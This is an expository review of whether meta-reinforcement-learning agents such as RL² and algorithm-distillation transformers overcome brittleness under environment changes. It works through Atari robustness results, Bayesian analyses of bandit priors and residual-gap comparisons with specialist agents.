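# Whether in-context adaptation removes or relocates brittleness in meta-reinforcement-learning agents

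## Brittle agents, adaptive agents and how to tell a cure from a relocation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and gets back a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the agent through a task repeatedly and adjusts the weights to make actions that brought more reward more likely. One run of the task from start to reset is a trial. A Markov decision process describes the task formally. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step.

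Agents trained on one task can beat expert humans at a game and then fail at a slightly altered version of it. Such a large loss of performance after a small change to the environment is called brittleness. Some newer agents train on many tasks and work out each new one from their own recent experience. This may only move the brittleness rather than remove it.

### Failure on an easier game

In Atari's table tennis game Pong, for example, the code moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to return shots by tracking the opponent, and nothing in training discourages this. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, removed this correlation by overwriting values in the game's memory so that the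 opponent's paddle froze whenever the ball travelled toward the agent. This "lazy enemy" makes the game no harder for a human player, and perhaps easier.

The score in Pong is points won minus points lost, up to 21. Two standard agents, DQN and PPO, fell from 19 and 18 to −15. Of the six pixel-based agents in the comparison, only IMPALA kept most of its score, dropping from 9 to 6, but it started as a weaker player.

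The study covered 17 games, including Pong, and every type of agent did worse overall when the games were changed. The losses depended on which cues the agent relied on. In Breakout, PPO scored 391 on the original game and 413 after the researchers turned all the bricks red, but only 4 after they turned the paddle and ball red. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels handled new colours well but still lost heavily on most changes to the gameplay. Some changes also removed chances to score. PPO dropped from 13,525 points to zero in Kangaroo when the monkeys were removed, but part of that drop is lost opportunity, because punching monkeys earns points in the original. The lazy opponent in Pong doesn't remove any chance to score.

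Blüml and colleagues also tested more than 120 people on 15 of the games. The players practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. They improved on 13 of the 15 games. The comparison with the agents is uneven, because the people had 15 minutes to notice what had changed, whereas the agents had frozen weights and received only the last four frames of the game as input. The study therefore shows that these agents do not carry their skill over to the altered games, but it does not test what an agent could do if it could learn from the first few lost points.

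Newer designs still have the weakness. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, and mild changes in a scene's appearance sharply reduced planning success for most of the models.

### Turning a change into one more task

An older remedy is to vary the environment during training, a practice called domain randomization. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent that cannot tell which environment it is in must use behaviour that works on average. In Biedenkapp's toy example, a hidden switch is set to 0 or 1 and the agent picks 0 or 1 at each step. The reward is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. If both settings are equally likely, an agent without memory averages half a point per step whatever it picks. An agent that remembers its first attempt and its reward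 knows the right answer from then on. Over *n* steps its expected total is *n* − ½, compared with *n*/2 for the agent without memory.

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains agents for this kind of situation by having them practise on many tasks, so that they learn how to learn a new one. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Training the robot from scratch in each customer's kitchen would be slow and dangerous, but a robot that has practised in many kitchens can arrive with a good procedure for finding the pots. The task distribution is the set of practice tasks and how often each one occurs.

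The basic method dates from late 2016, when two groups published it independently: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. It now usually goes by the name RL². Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution and clear the agent's memory.
2. Let the agent act on that task, usually for several trials. At every step the network receives the current observation together with its own last action and the reward that followed. The memory, a set of internal activations in a recurrent neural network, carries over from one trial to the next.
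3. Adjust the weights, using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise the total reward over the whole series of trials.

An adaptation period is a series of trials on one task in which the agent keeps its memory from trial to trial. (In the original papers, Duan and colleagues call this series a "trial", and Wang and colleagues call it an "episode".) After training, the researchers freeze the weights and give the agent new tasks. Any improvement then can come only from the history in the agent's memory, and this is called in-context adaptation.

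In the notation of Beck and colleagues, slightly simplified, RL² looks for the weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E_M [ E ( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) ]

Here M is a task drawn from the task distribution. The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁ and so on, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The inner average is over everything that might happen when the agent with weights θ acts on task M, and the outer average is over tasks.

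Two features of the formula matter for brittleness. First, the sum runs across trials, so using the first trial to search can increase the total if later trials benefit enough. Second, each task is weighted by its frequency, so a task drawn once in a thousand times gets a thousandth of the weight in the average, and a task that is never drawn gets none.

Wang and colleagues show how quickly an agent can adapt, using a version of an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow ran on monkeys in 1949. The agent sees two pictures, one of which always brings a reward and the other a penalty, and chooses between them up to ten times while the pictures swap sides at random. When tested with frozen weights on new pictures, under the same rule as in training, a successful agent guessed on its first choice and then picked the rewarded picture every time. With the better of two network designs, 43%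 of training runs reached top performance.

In-context adaptation might cure brittleness because, to an agent like this, Pong with a lazy opponent is one more task to work out. The agent would lose a few points, detect that the old cue had stopped working, and switch to another. But the same formula also gives reason for doubt. Beck and colleagues describe meta-RL as a trade in which the agent learns new tasks faster but needs more training data and is less general at test time. They contrast RL² with MAML, which keeps updating its weights by ordinary gradient steps at test time and can therefore, under certain conditions, learn tasks unlike any in training. At test time, RL² has only the procedure that training put into its weights.

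*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relays a hypothesis that the early agents may have been recognizing tasks rather than learning unfamiliar ones. On this view, they identified the training task most similar to the new one and acted as if they were back in it. The survey reports that later systems, including DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, perform much better on unfamiliar tasks, and it lists the reason as an open problem.

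### The residual-gap test

The natural way to tell a cure from a relocation is to compare the adaptive agent with a specialist trained directly on the changed task. The residual gap is the difference between the specialist's score and the adaptive agent's score after it has adapted. Suppose a specialist trained against the lazy Pong opponent scores 20, and an adaptive agent starts at −15. If the adaptive agent reaches 20 within a handful of trials, adaptation has removed the brittleness. If it needs five hundred trials, the brittleness has become a delay, which may be acceptable in a video game, where trials are easy to run, but not on a robot that can fall over. If the score levels off at −5 and never improves with more trials, adaptation has only relocated the brittleness. Experiments are finite, so in practice researchers have to infer this last outcome from a curve that has stayed flat.

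A closed gap is weaker evidence of in-context adaptation if the agent never needed its memory. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, studied a small grid world with a hidden wind that pushes the agent in one direction. They measured how much knowing the wind improves predictions of the agent's next position. Across all interior positions, with every wind equally likely, the gain was 0.871 on their information scale. At the positions the agent reached, it was 0.077. When the wind has blown an agent against the left wall, for example, its position reveals the wind without any history. When the researchers moved the agent to a random spot every two steps, the gain rose to 0.723. Their agents moved at random and the measure covers only one step ahead, so the numbers do not carry over to trained agents. Even so, a trained agent's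 success under varied physics counts as in-context adaptation only if its scores rise with experience or fall when its memory is erased.

A remaining performance gap can also mislead, because training may have been incomplete. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on small random tasks drawn from the same distribution as its training tasks. With 10 trials per task, it beat the best hand-designed method, 156.2 to 150.2, but with 100 trials it fell behind, 1,913.7 to 1,973.9. They found a similar shortfall in their hardest bandit problem, a choice among 50 slot machines over 500 pulls. When they trained the same network to imitate a near-optimal strategy on that problem, the shortfall disappeared, so the network could implement a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found. A gap on changed tasks is therefore most informative when it is clearly wider than the gap on familiar ones.

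Even a solid, lasting gap shows only that some brittleness remains. To claim that it was relocated, one has to identify where it went, and there are three main candidates.

The most obvious place brittleness could relocate to is the task prior, the expectations about new tasks that training leaves in the weights. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained on pairs of slot machines with linked odds did worse when the odds were independent. An experimenter can test for this by changing the task distribution, retraining, and checking whether the agent fails on different tasks.

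Another is the length of memory. An agent cannot use evidence that has dropped out of its memory, or that arrives later than any adaptation period it trained on. Beck and colleagues note that RL² could in principle run for very long periods, but that the methods of the time could not train a recurrent network over millions of steps.

The last is the history the agent learns from. Moeini and colleagues report that agents trained with expert demonstrations in memory often do much worse when the memory holds mediocre play instead, even though the task and the weights are the same.

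How likely a gap is to stay open also depends on how the change relates to the training tasks. Some changes fall inside the training range, such as a new maze of a familiar size. Others are rare, meaning the task distribution seldom produces them. Still others lie outside the distribution's support, meaning it gives them zero probability. The usual label "out-of-distribution" covers both of the last two kinds, but an agent can fail on them for different reasons.

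When some tasks are rare, training can reward an agent for ignoring the evidence about which task it faces. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, contains a proof for the simplest case, with two situations and two actions. The policy's preference between the actions splits into a part that depends on the situation and a constant part. When the two situations are close enough to equally common, training converges on a policy that responds to the situation. When one is much more common, training also builds up the constant part, because favouring the action that suits that situation raises the average reward. The policy then does poorly if the mix of situations changes.

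Training gives the agent no signal about tasks outside the support of the training distribution. A strictly Bayesian learner could never infer that it faces a task to which it had assigned zero probability, though a neural network may still generalize somewhat beyond its training tasks. Widening the distribution to cover every task takes a lot of training. Beck and colleagues cite a result by Rimon and colleagues in which the bound on the number of training tasks needed for near-optimal adaptation grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary.

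Duan and colleagues' maze experiment shows how the test works on real data. They trained an agent to find a target in 5×5 mazes, with two trials in each maze, and then tested it on new layouts for five trials. In the best training run, the average successful path shortened from 52.4 steps in the first trial to 39.1 in the second, so the agent was using what it had seen. Paths then lengthened slightly, to between 42 and 44 steps, over the three trials beyond the training length.

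In 9×9 mazes, which were outside the training distribution, the agent still found the target about 97% of the time on its first trial. Its average path fell from 180.1 steps on the first trial to 151.8 on the second, then rose to between 162 and 170 on later trials. The second path was no longer than the first in 71.4% of the large mazes, compared with 91.7% of the small ones. The agent therefore still adapted in the larger mazes, but less well, and it stopped improving after the second trial, which looks like relocation. But a larger maze is an unfamiliar task that also requires the agent to remember a longer history, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. Duan and colleagues also do not report results for an agent trained on the large mazes, so the size of the residual gap is unknown.

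## Bandit agents and the cost of a wrong prior

Bandit problems are the simplest setting for seeing how a task prior can make an agent brittle. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines (called arms) with unknown odds. Researchers can calculate the best possible strategy for small bandits exactly, so they can compare meta-trained agents with it and work out how much reward an agent loses when its prior is wrong.

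### Why training with memory leads to Bayesian behaviour

Prediction is the easiest case. Suppose every training task is a coin with its own bias, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and a network has to give the probability of heads before each flip without seeing the bias. Most training sequences that begin with three heads come from coins that favour heads, and in 80% of those that begin this way, the fourth flip is also heads. Predicting 80% after three heads therefore scores best, and training pushes the network towards it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence, gives the same figure, although nobody programmed the rule into the network.

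Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the general argument. Let P(τ) be the frequency of task τ in training. Across all tasks, a sequence of observations x then turns up with probability

ξ(x) = Σ_τ P(τ) · P(x | τ)

If the network gives the sequence probability π(x) and pays a penalty of −log π(x), its average penalty exceeds the lowest achievable one by

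E_ξ [ log ξ(x) − log π(x) ]

This excess is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals ξ. To predict as ξ does, the network has to behave as if it weighted each task by

P(τ | history) ∝ P(history | τ) · P(τ)

The last factor is the task prior. Because it multiplies the evidence, no history can raise a task that starts at zero.

The same argument applies to decisions. Meta-RL maximizes total reward averaged over the training tasks, so its ideal result is the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the best policy for an agent that knows the task distribution but not which task it faces. This policy explores an uncertain arm when the information gained is worth more over the remaining pulls than the reward given up now. A real network learns this policy only if it can represent it and training finds it.

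### Trained networks against the exact solution

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions. They trained ten recurrent networks per task, on runs of 20 steps. They compared the networks' probabilities with the exact ones on the prediction tasks, and compared rewards on the bandits because different policies can be equally good. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents on both kinds of task. Agents whose memory was limited to a short window of recent steps did much worse.

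Two agents can behave alike and still compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared their internal states. In the coin task, an exact Bayesian agent only has to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. The researchers gave the trained agent and the exact agent the same history, then trained a small network to translate the trained agent's internal state into the exact agent's, and another to do the reverse. A translation is good if the receiving agent produces the right output when started from the translated state.

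Translating internal states from the trained network to the exact agent worked very well. Translating in the opposite direction sometimes gave wrong outputs, probably because the network stores more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can leave the network in different states, and training doesn't penalize storing the extra information. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often had states that translated well, because a large random network keeps some trace of everything it receives. The match between internal states is therefore weaker evidence than the match between outputs.

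In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) later ran the same kind of comparison on a wider set of tasks that included harder cases. One was an "oracle bandit" with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives 1 or less, but the amount reveals which arm gives 5 (a reward of 0.3 means arm three). The best strategy is to pull the eleventh arm first, giving up a little reward, and then collect 5 on every later pull. Conventional meta-RL agents struggled on tasks where they had to seek out information like this, whereas agents also trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards learned the optimal policy. The conventional agents fell short even though their prior was correct, because training on reward alone did not lead them to the right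 procedure.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, applied a stricter test to transformers trained to name the best arm from a record of past pulls. In their bandits, a Bayesian agent needs only summary totals from that record, so sorting the pulls by reward should not change its choice. Sorting shifted the standard model's choices in every test. Making the network ignore order fixed this, but replacing individual rewards still shifted its choices, even when each arm's average stayed about the same.

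One variant failed such tests even though its rewards in one family of bandits closely followed those of Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method. Thompson sampling draws one of the possible sets of odds at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and pulls the arm that is best under that set. But with 5,000 sampled tasks per test, Chen and colleagues could detect very small deviations. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in the network, but they don't show that the deviations reduced reward by much. The Bayesian account is still a good first approximation for predicting where an agent will lose reward.

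### Two wrong priors

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull and a risky arm that gives either 1 or 0. The risky arm's true chance of giving 1 is only 20%, so each pull earns 0.3 less on average than the safe arm. The agent knows the safe arm's reward and always picks the arm with the higher expected reward.

Suppose training has left the agent with a Beta(50, 5) prior on the risky arm. This prior works like a memory of 50 wins and 5 losses, and each new pull adds one to the matching count. The agent starts out expecting 50/55, or about 0.91. After *n* pulls it has seen 0.2*n* wins on average, and its expected payoff is about

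(50 + 0.2n) / (55 + n)

This falls to 0.5 when 50 + 0.2*n* = 27.5 + 0.5*n*, which gives *n* = 75. The agent switches to the safe arm after about 75 pulls, having lost about 75 × 0.3 = 22.5, and loses nothing more after that. In single runs the timing of the switch varies by chance, mostly between 50 and 100 pulls.

Now suppose the prior allows only a payoff of 0.8 or 0.9, with equal probability. The agent still learns from its pulls, and after ten typical ones, with two wins and eight losses, it favours 0.8 by about 200 to 1. But its estimate of the payoff can never drop below 0.8, so it never switches. It becomes almost certain of a wrong answer and keeps losing 0.3 per pull, a total of 22.5 after 75 pulls and 300 after 1,000.

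The two agents behave identically for the first few dozen pulls, even though the first error only causes a delay and the second is permanent. A researcher who stopped the test at 20 pulls would see two identical flat curves.

The second agent would recover if its prior gave the truth even a very small probability. With a one-in-a-million chance on the true payoff of 0.2, it would switch after about 16 typical pulls. That is much sooner than the Beta(50, 5) agent, whose prior covers every payoff between 0 and 1 but gives only about a 2 in 100 billion chance that the risky arm is worse than the safe one. The delay in adapting to a "rare" payoff can therefore vary widely, depending on how much probability the prior puts near the truth and how clearly the evidence distinguishes the truth from the alternatives.

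Even a prior that covers every possible reward rate does not guarantee recovery. If the example is reversed, so that the risky arm's true average reward is 0.8 and the prior is Beta(5, 50), the agent expects only 0.09 from the risky arm and always pulls the safe one. It loses an average of 0.3 per pull and never collects the evidence that would correct it. The optimistic agent recovered only because its mistake made it keep pulling the arm it was wrong about. A Bayes-optimal agent calculates the value of information from the same prior, so if the prior is pessimistic enough, it will conclude that exploring isn't worthwhile.

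Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed how Thompson sampling's loss grows as the prior gives the true task less probability. They studied two arms and two candidate descriptions of the arms, with prior probability *p* on the true description. If no single reward can shift the odds between the descriptions by more than a fixed factor, the loss over *T* pulls, compared with always choosing the better arm, grows at most in proportion to √(T/p). When *p* is small, the hardest problems reach this rate, so making the true description a hundred times less probable makes the worst-case loss ten times larger.

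In Liu and Li's hard case, only one arm's reward differs between the two descriptions, and that arm is the better one under the true description. An agent that gives the true description a low prior probability *p* seldom pulls this arm, even though no other arm provides evidence about which description is true. At *p* = 0, Thompson sampling never draws the true description, and the loss can grow with every pull.

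### A slightly wrong mix of tasks

Liu and Li's result concerns a single true task. A designer may instead want to know how much an agent loses on average when the mix of tasks in use differs a little from the mix in training. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, answer this for Thompson sampling. Nature draws each task from the true distribution P_θ, while the agent uses the prior P_θ′. Let R(θ, TS(θ′)) be the agent's expected total reward over *H* pulls. If the average payoffs of the best and worst arms never differ by more than *B* under the true distribution, then

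| R(θ, TS(θ)) − R(θ, TS(θ′)) | ≤ 2H² · TV(P_θ ‖ P_θ′) · B

TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound holds for priors of any shape and any number of arms.

The square of *H* comes from two effects. At each pull, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with an average probability of at most 2 · TV, so the chance that it changes any choice over *H* pulls is at most 2*H* · TV. Once a choice has changed, the agent can lose up to *B* on every pull, or *BH* in all. Multiplying the two gives the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss reaches about *H*² · TV / 2, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and far more arms than pulls, so no general bound can grow more slowly than *H*².

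For long adaptation periods the guarantee runs out. Take *B* = 1 and a distance of 0.001:

| Pulls in the adaptation period | Bound on lost reward | Most that any agent could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |

From 500 pulls on, the bound does not rule out any possible loss, though actual losses may be far smaller. Simchowitz and colleagues note that over very long periods, Bayesian algorithms should converge to the best policy as long as the prior gives the truth some small probability, a "grain of truth". Neither the bound nor this convergence argument is much use to a designer for periods in between.

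The theorem also provides little assurance under the kind of change that exposes brittleness. If the new environment is one particular task, the true distribution puts all its probability on that task, and its distance from a broad training prior is close to 1, so the bound is uninformative from the first pull. The theorem also applies only to Bayesian agents whose choice probabilities change little when their beliefs change little. Thompson sampling meets this condition, but the agent in the worked example and an exactly Bayes-optimal agent do not, because a tiny change in beliefs can flip their choice from one arm to the other.

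In-context adaptation can fail when the mix of tasks changes, even if every task in the new mix is familiar. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every bias, froze the weights and searched for a short prefix, fed in before the flips, that would make the network predict optimally on a new target. They found one for a single coin with a bias of 0.2, but none for an even mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, although training had covered both. More history narrows the network's predictions to a single bias, not to a choice between two. Retraining the weights did produce optimal predictions for the mixture.

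### Histories that training never covered

These calculations assume that the agent keeps behaving like a Bayesian, but training enforces that only for histories it produces often enough. Suppose a network is trained on risky arms that win with probability 0.8 or 0.9. Two wins and eight losses would come up about once in 27,000 sets of ten pulls, so the network could respond to that record in almost any way without hurting its training score. It might keep pulling, as an exact Bayesian would, or switch to the safe arm. A network can therefore sometimes recover when its training prior gives the true win probability zero weight, which an exact Bayesian cannot do, but even a broad prior does not guarantee that it will adapt correctly.

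Sometimes the network's freedom helps it. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026), a transformer trained on random nine-state tasks was tested on a 3×3 grid with a cliff, a layout that its training would rarely or never have produced. With frozen weights, it reached the goal in an average of 4.56 steps, compared with an optimum of 4.50 and 52.84 for random movement. The network had learned the update rule of SARSA, a classic reinforcement-learning algorithm that works on grids as well as on random tasks. It did learn an unfamiliar task, but the test was gentle, because the grid had as many states as the training tasks and the network received it in the same scrambled numerical format.

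Genewein and colleagues also found that the most effective prefixes for their coin networks were strings of numbers that no sequence of flips could produce, which worked better than the best real sequence of the same length. They had to search for these strings deliberately, and they say the Bayesian theory does not cover such inputs.

### Training agents to act differently when they lack knowledge

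A Bayes-optimal agent treats an arm it knows nothing about the same way it treats a gamble with known odds, taking the odds from its prior. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) distinguish risk, where the agent can work out the probabilities, from ambiguity, where it cannot, and propose a way to train agents that respond to ambiguity.

Their method trains a group of agents independently on the same familiar tasks. The agents end up agreeing about those tasks, but training doesn't constrain their value estimates on unfamiliar inputs, so the estimates diverge there. A top-level agent then learns to act on the group's estimates. It trains on the familiar tasks and on some that are new to the group, so it encounters disagreement and the outcomes that tend to follow.

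In the first ambiguity experiment, the agent saw the contents of two urns, each with ten marbles, and chose one for a random draw. Green marbles gave a reward of 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. The group of 20 agents trained on these three colours, and the top-level agent also trained on blue marbles. The test added yellow marbles, which neither had seen. The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the group's estimates differed from one another. The top-level agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had given poor rewards in training, and preferred them if blue marbles had given good rewards. The same pattern appeared when the agent could not see the contents and had to learn about the urns over 20 draws.

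Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested agents in a small grid world, where each agent had 80 steps to collect marbles scattered around a room. Agents that had been rewarded well for blue marbles picked up more of the new gray marbles than agents that had been rewarded poorly for blue ones. Both groups still collected green marbles and avoided red ones.

The method is inherently arbitrary, because blue marbles are no evidence about yellow or gray ones. The designer sets the agent's caution by choosing the ambiguous examples and their rewards. The top-level agent also has to depend on the group, because if it sees the task directly, it may learn to ignore the disagreement signal, which then cannot help in a new situation. In the urn experiments, the researchers therefore gave it only the average and spread of the group's estimates. They left caution that varies with the context to future work.

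A new colour is also easy to detect, because it is visible as soon as the marble appears. In the bandit with payoffs of 0.8 or 0.9, the unfamiliar arm looks like every other arm, and only the run of losses is unusual. Twenty agents that had all closely learned the Bayesian rule would agree to keep pulling it, so the top-level agent would get no warning. When there is a warning, a cautious agent avoids the loss but does not learn what the new object is worth. In the grid world, the cautious agents left more gray marbles untouched and also collected slightly fewer green ones, because steering around both red and gray marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

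## Algorithm distillation: copying a learning process instead of a skill

An RL² agent learns how to adapt by earning reward on its training tasks, so its prior comes to match those tasks. Algorithm distillation trains by imitation instead. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to copy an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm's entire training run, from its first attempts to its final skill. An ordinary algorithm starts each task with few assumptions about it. If the copy does too, a change in the mix of tasks should harm it less than it would an RL² agent.

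### Recording learners and imitating them

The method has three steps:

1. Draw many tasks from the task distribution. On each one, train a separate agent from scratch with an ordinary algorithm, called the source algorithm, and save every observation, action and reward in order. The record for one task is a learning history.
2. Cut random stretches out of these histories, each long enough to span several trials. Train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the source agent's next action from everything that precedes it in the stretch.
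3. Freeze the weights and put the network into a new task with an empty memory. Its predictions now serve as its own actions, and its memory fills with the results.

Training minimizes the loss

L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ( a_t⁽ⁿ⁾ | h_{t−1}⁽ⁿ⁾, o_t⁽ⁿ⁾ )

The index *n* runs over the tasks and *t* over the steps. The source agent's action is a, the current observation is o, and h is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to the previous step. P_θ is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the action. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to the source agent's actions. Rewards enter only as part of the history, and the loss does not depend on how much reward the network itself earns.

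The network can still learn to improve, because the source agents improved. After a source agent finds the goal by chance, its later trials tend to reach the goal more often. To predict those later actions, the network has to estimate from the history how skilled the source agent is and how its latest results will change its behaviour. When the network is given its own history instead, it acts slightly better than that history, and the better actions then become part of the history. The network can also improve in larger steps than the source agent did. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth trial of each source agent's history, the resulting agent learned much faster than the algorithm it had copied.

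Imitating experts does not have this effect. Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with an equally long memory, only on records of expert play, a method they call expert distillation. In a task with a hidden goal, an expert walks straight to the goal in every trial, so the records contain no searching and no change of plan after a failed attempt. A network trained on them therefore has no examples of searching to imitate when it has to search in a new task. In most of the environments, its score stayed flat or fell.

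Laskin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of imitation more directly by filling each network's memory with records from source agents at various stages of learning, from nearly random to nearly expert, and then letting it continue. The expert-trained network improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the records, while the distilled network improved from every starting level until it was close to optimal.

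### Odd and even arms

Laskin and colleagues used a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls to test the effect of changing the task mix. The reward was more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, and under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The source algorithm was UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is pulled more, then picks the highest-scoring arm.

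On bandits from the training distribution, the distilled agent and an RL² agent both learned reliably. After the switch to even arms, only the distilled agent still learned reliably, and it scored nearly as well as UCB. Expert distillation did poorly in both cases. Replacing RL²'s usual recurrent network with a transformer generally didn't help, so the type of network probably doesn't explain the difference.

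A likelier explanation is that the agents were trained to do different things. UCB chooses based on how often each arm has been pulled and the rewards it has returned, so it scores arms 3 and 4 equally if they have the same record. The training histories contain more pulls on odd arms, but once an arm's record is known, its number adds almost nothing to a prediction of UCB's choice. UCB also tries every arm early on, so every history includes examples of what to do with the even arms.

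RL², by contrast, gets more reward in training if it tries the odd arms first, because they are usually better. It also generates its own training data, so as it chooses odd arms more often, it collects less experience of high-reward even arms.

Bandits that favour even arms were rare in training but did occur, so an ideal Bayesian agent should recover. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit numbers for a version of the test, so we can estimate how quickly. In 95% of the training bandits, odd arms gave a reward with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and even arms with a probability between 0 and 0.5. In the other 5%, the ranges were swapped.

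A Bayesian agent trained on this mix starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the odd-numbered arms are the good ones. An untried odd-numbered arm gives no reward 25% of the time if the agent is right and 75% of the time if it is wrong, so each such failure divides the odds by three and each success multiplies them by three. In a swapped bandit, three out of four of these pulls fail, so the odds are about even after five or six pulls. By then, the agent has lost roughly 3 points out of a possible 100 because of its mistake.

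If Laskin and colleagues' bandits were similar, RL²'s failure over 100 pulls was far larger than an accurate prior would cause. The agent probably learned the common bandits well and the rare ones badly, because the rare ones contributed little to its training score. The bandit result is good evidence that imitation can avoid this problem, but it doesn't show that every reward-trained agent must have it.

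Sinii and colleagues' own agent performed nearly as well as its source algorithm, Thompson sampling, both when the even arms were better and when all arms had the same range. But their network receives a new random code for each arm at every training step, which makes it harder to memorize that particular arms are good. Because of this change to the method, their result is weaker evidence about plain distillation.

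An agent that copies a learning algorithm also copies its weaknesses. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, point out that most source algorithms change their policy gradually, some of them deliberately. These algorithms can take many updates to learn from a discovery and repeat poor actions in the meantime, and an agent that imitates them does the same. To address this, Son and colleagues also train the network to predict the results of actions, so that it can plan ahead instead of only imitating.

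### Hidden goals and hidden keys

Laskin and colleagues' other tests require the agent to move around. In Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of a 9×9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It observes only its own coordinates and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. Each task puts the goal in one of the 81 squares and keeps it there from trial to trial, so there are 81 possible tasks.

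In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with a reward of 1 for each. The two locations give 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. The distilled agent performed almost optimally on a test set of mostly unseen tasks. In both environments it matched an RL² agent trained for a billion steps. In a third environment, a 3D water maze that the agent sees as images, it came within 13% of RL².

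The source algorithm trains a separate agent on each task, so these agents can serve as the specialists in a residual-gap test. The gap was small, with the specialists' final scores slightly higher than the distilled agent's. The distilled agent needed far less experience to reach its own final score.

This result depended on the length of the agent's memory. Improvement from trial to trial began to appear with a memory of about one trial, and near-optimal learning required two to four. A memory that long is easy to provide when a trial lasts 20 or 50 steps, but trials in many environments last thousands, and the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of its input length. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) still treats this computation as a central obstacle and tries to reduce it by repeatedly compressing older experience.

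The result also depended on the number of training tasks. Laskin and colleagues varied this number in Dark Key-to-Door and tested every agent on the same new tasks:

| Training tasks | Learning on new tasks within 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | None |
| 37, 75 or 151 | Some, but poor performance overall |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | Best results |

The source algorithm can learn any of the 6,561 tasks from scratch, and each history records it learning one of them from start to finish. Yet a network that imitated 18 of these histories could not learn a nineteenth task, so it had copied something narrower than the algorithm. Imitation therefore does not remove the task prior. The network learns a general rule only when the training tasks are varied enough to make that rule the easiest way to predict the actions.

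Other researchers have had less success with the method. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), which proposes a competing design, trained distilled agents on 80 Dark Room goals and tested them on 20 others. The agents improved little from trial to trial, especially on larger grids. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but the result suggests that distillation is harder to get working than the original paper implies.

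### A much simpler rule might be enough

*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, disputes that these agents learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm at all. It argues that the training and test tasks are nearly identical. All Dark Room tasks share the same grid, moves and starting point, and differ only in the goal's position. Once the agent's memory contains a rewarded trial, it also contains the goal's location. An agent could then succeed with a simple rule: if an earlier trial brought a reward, return to where it was found, and otherwise wander around.

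The post also explains why expert distillation fails. If every trial in the expert records is rewarded, the network cannot learn to respond differently to success and failure. It probably heads for a goal position from training and keeps returning there even when it gets no reward. On this account, distillation needs records of both successes and failures, but it does not need to copy a general algorithm. The post's author would have changed their mind if an agent trained on Dark Room had learned a truly different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

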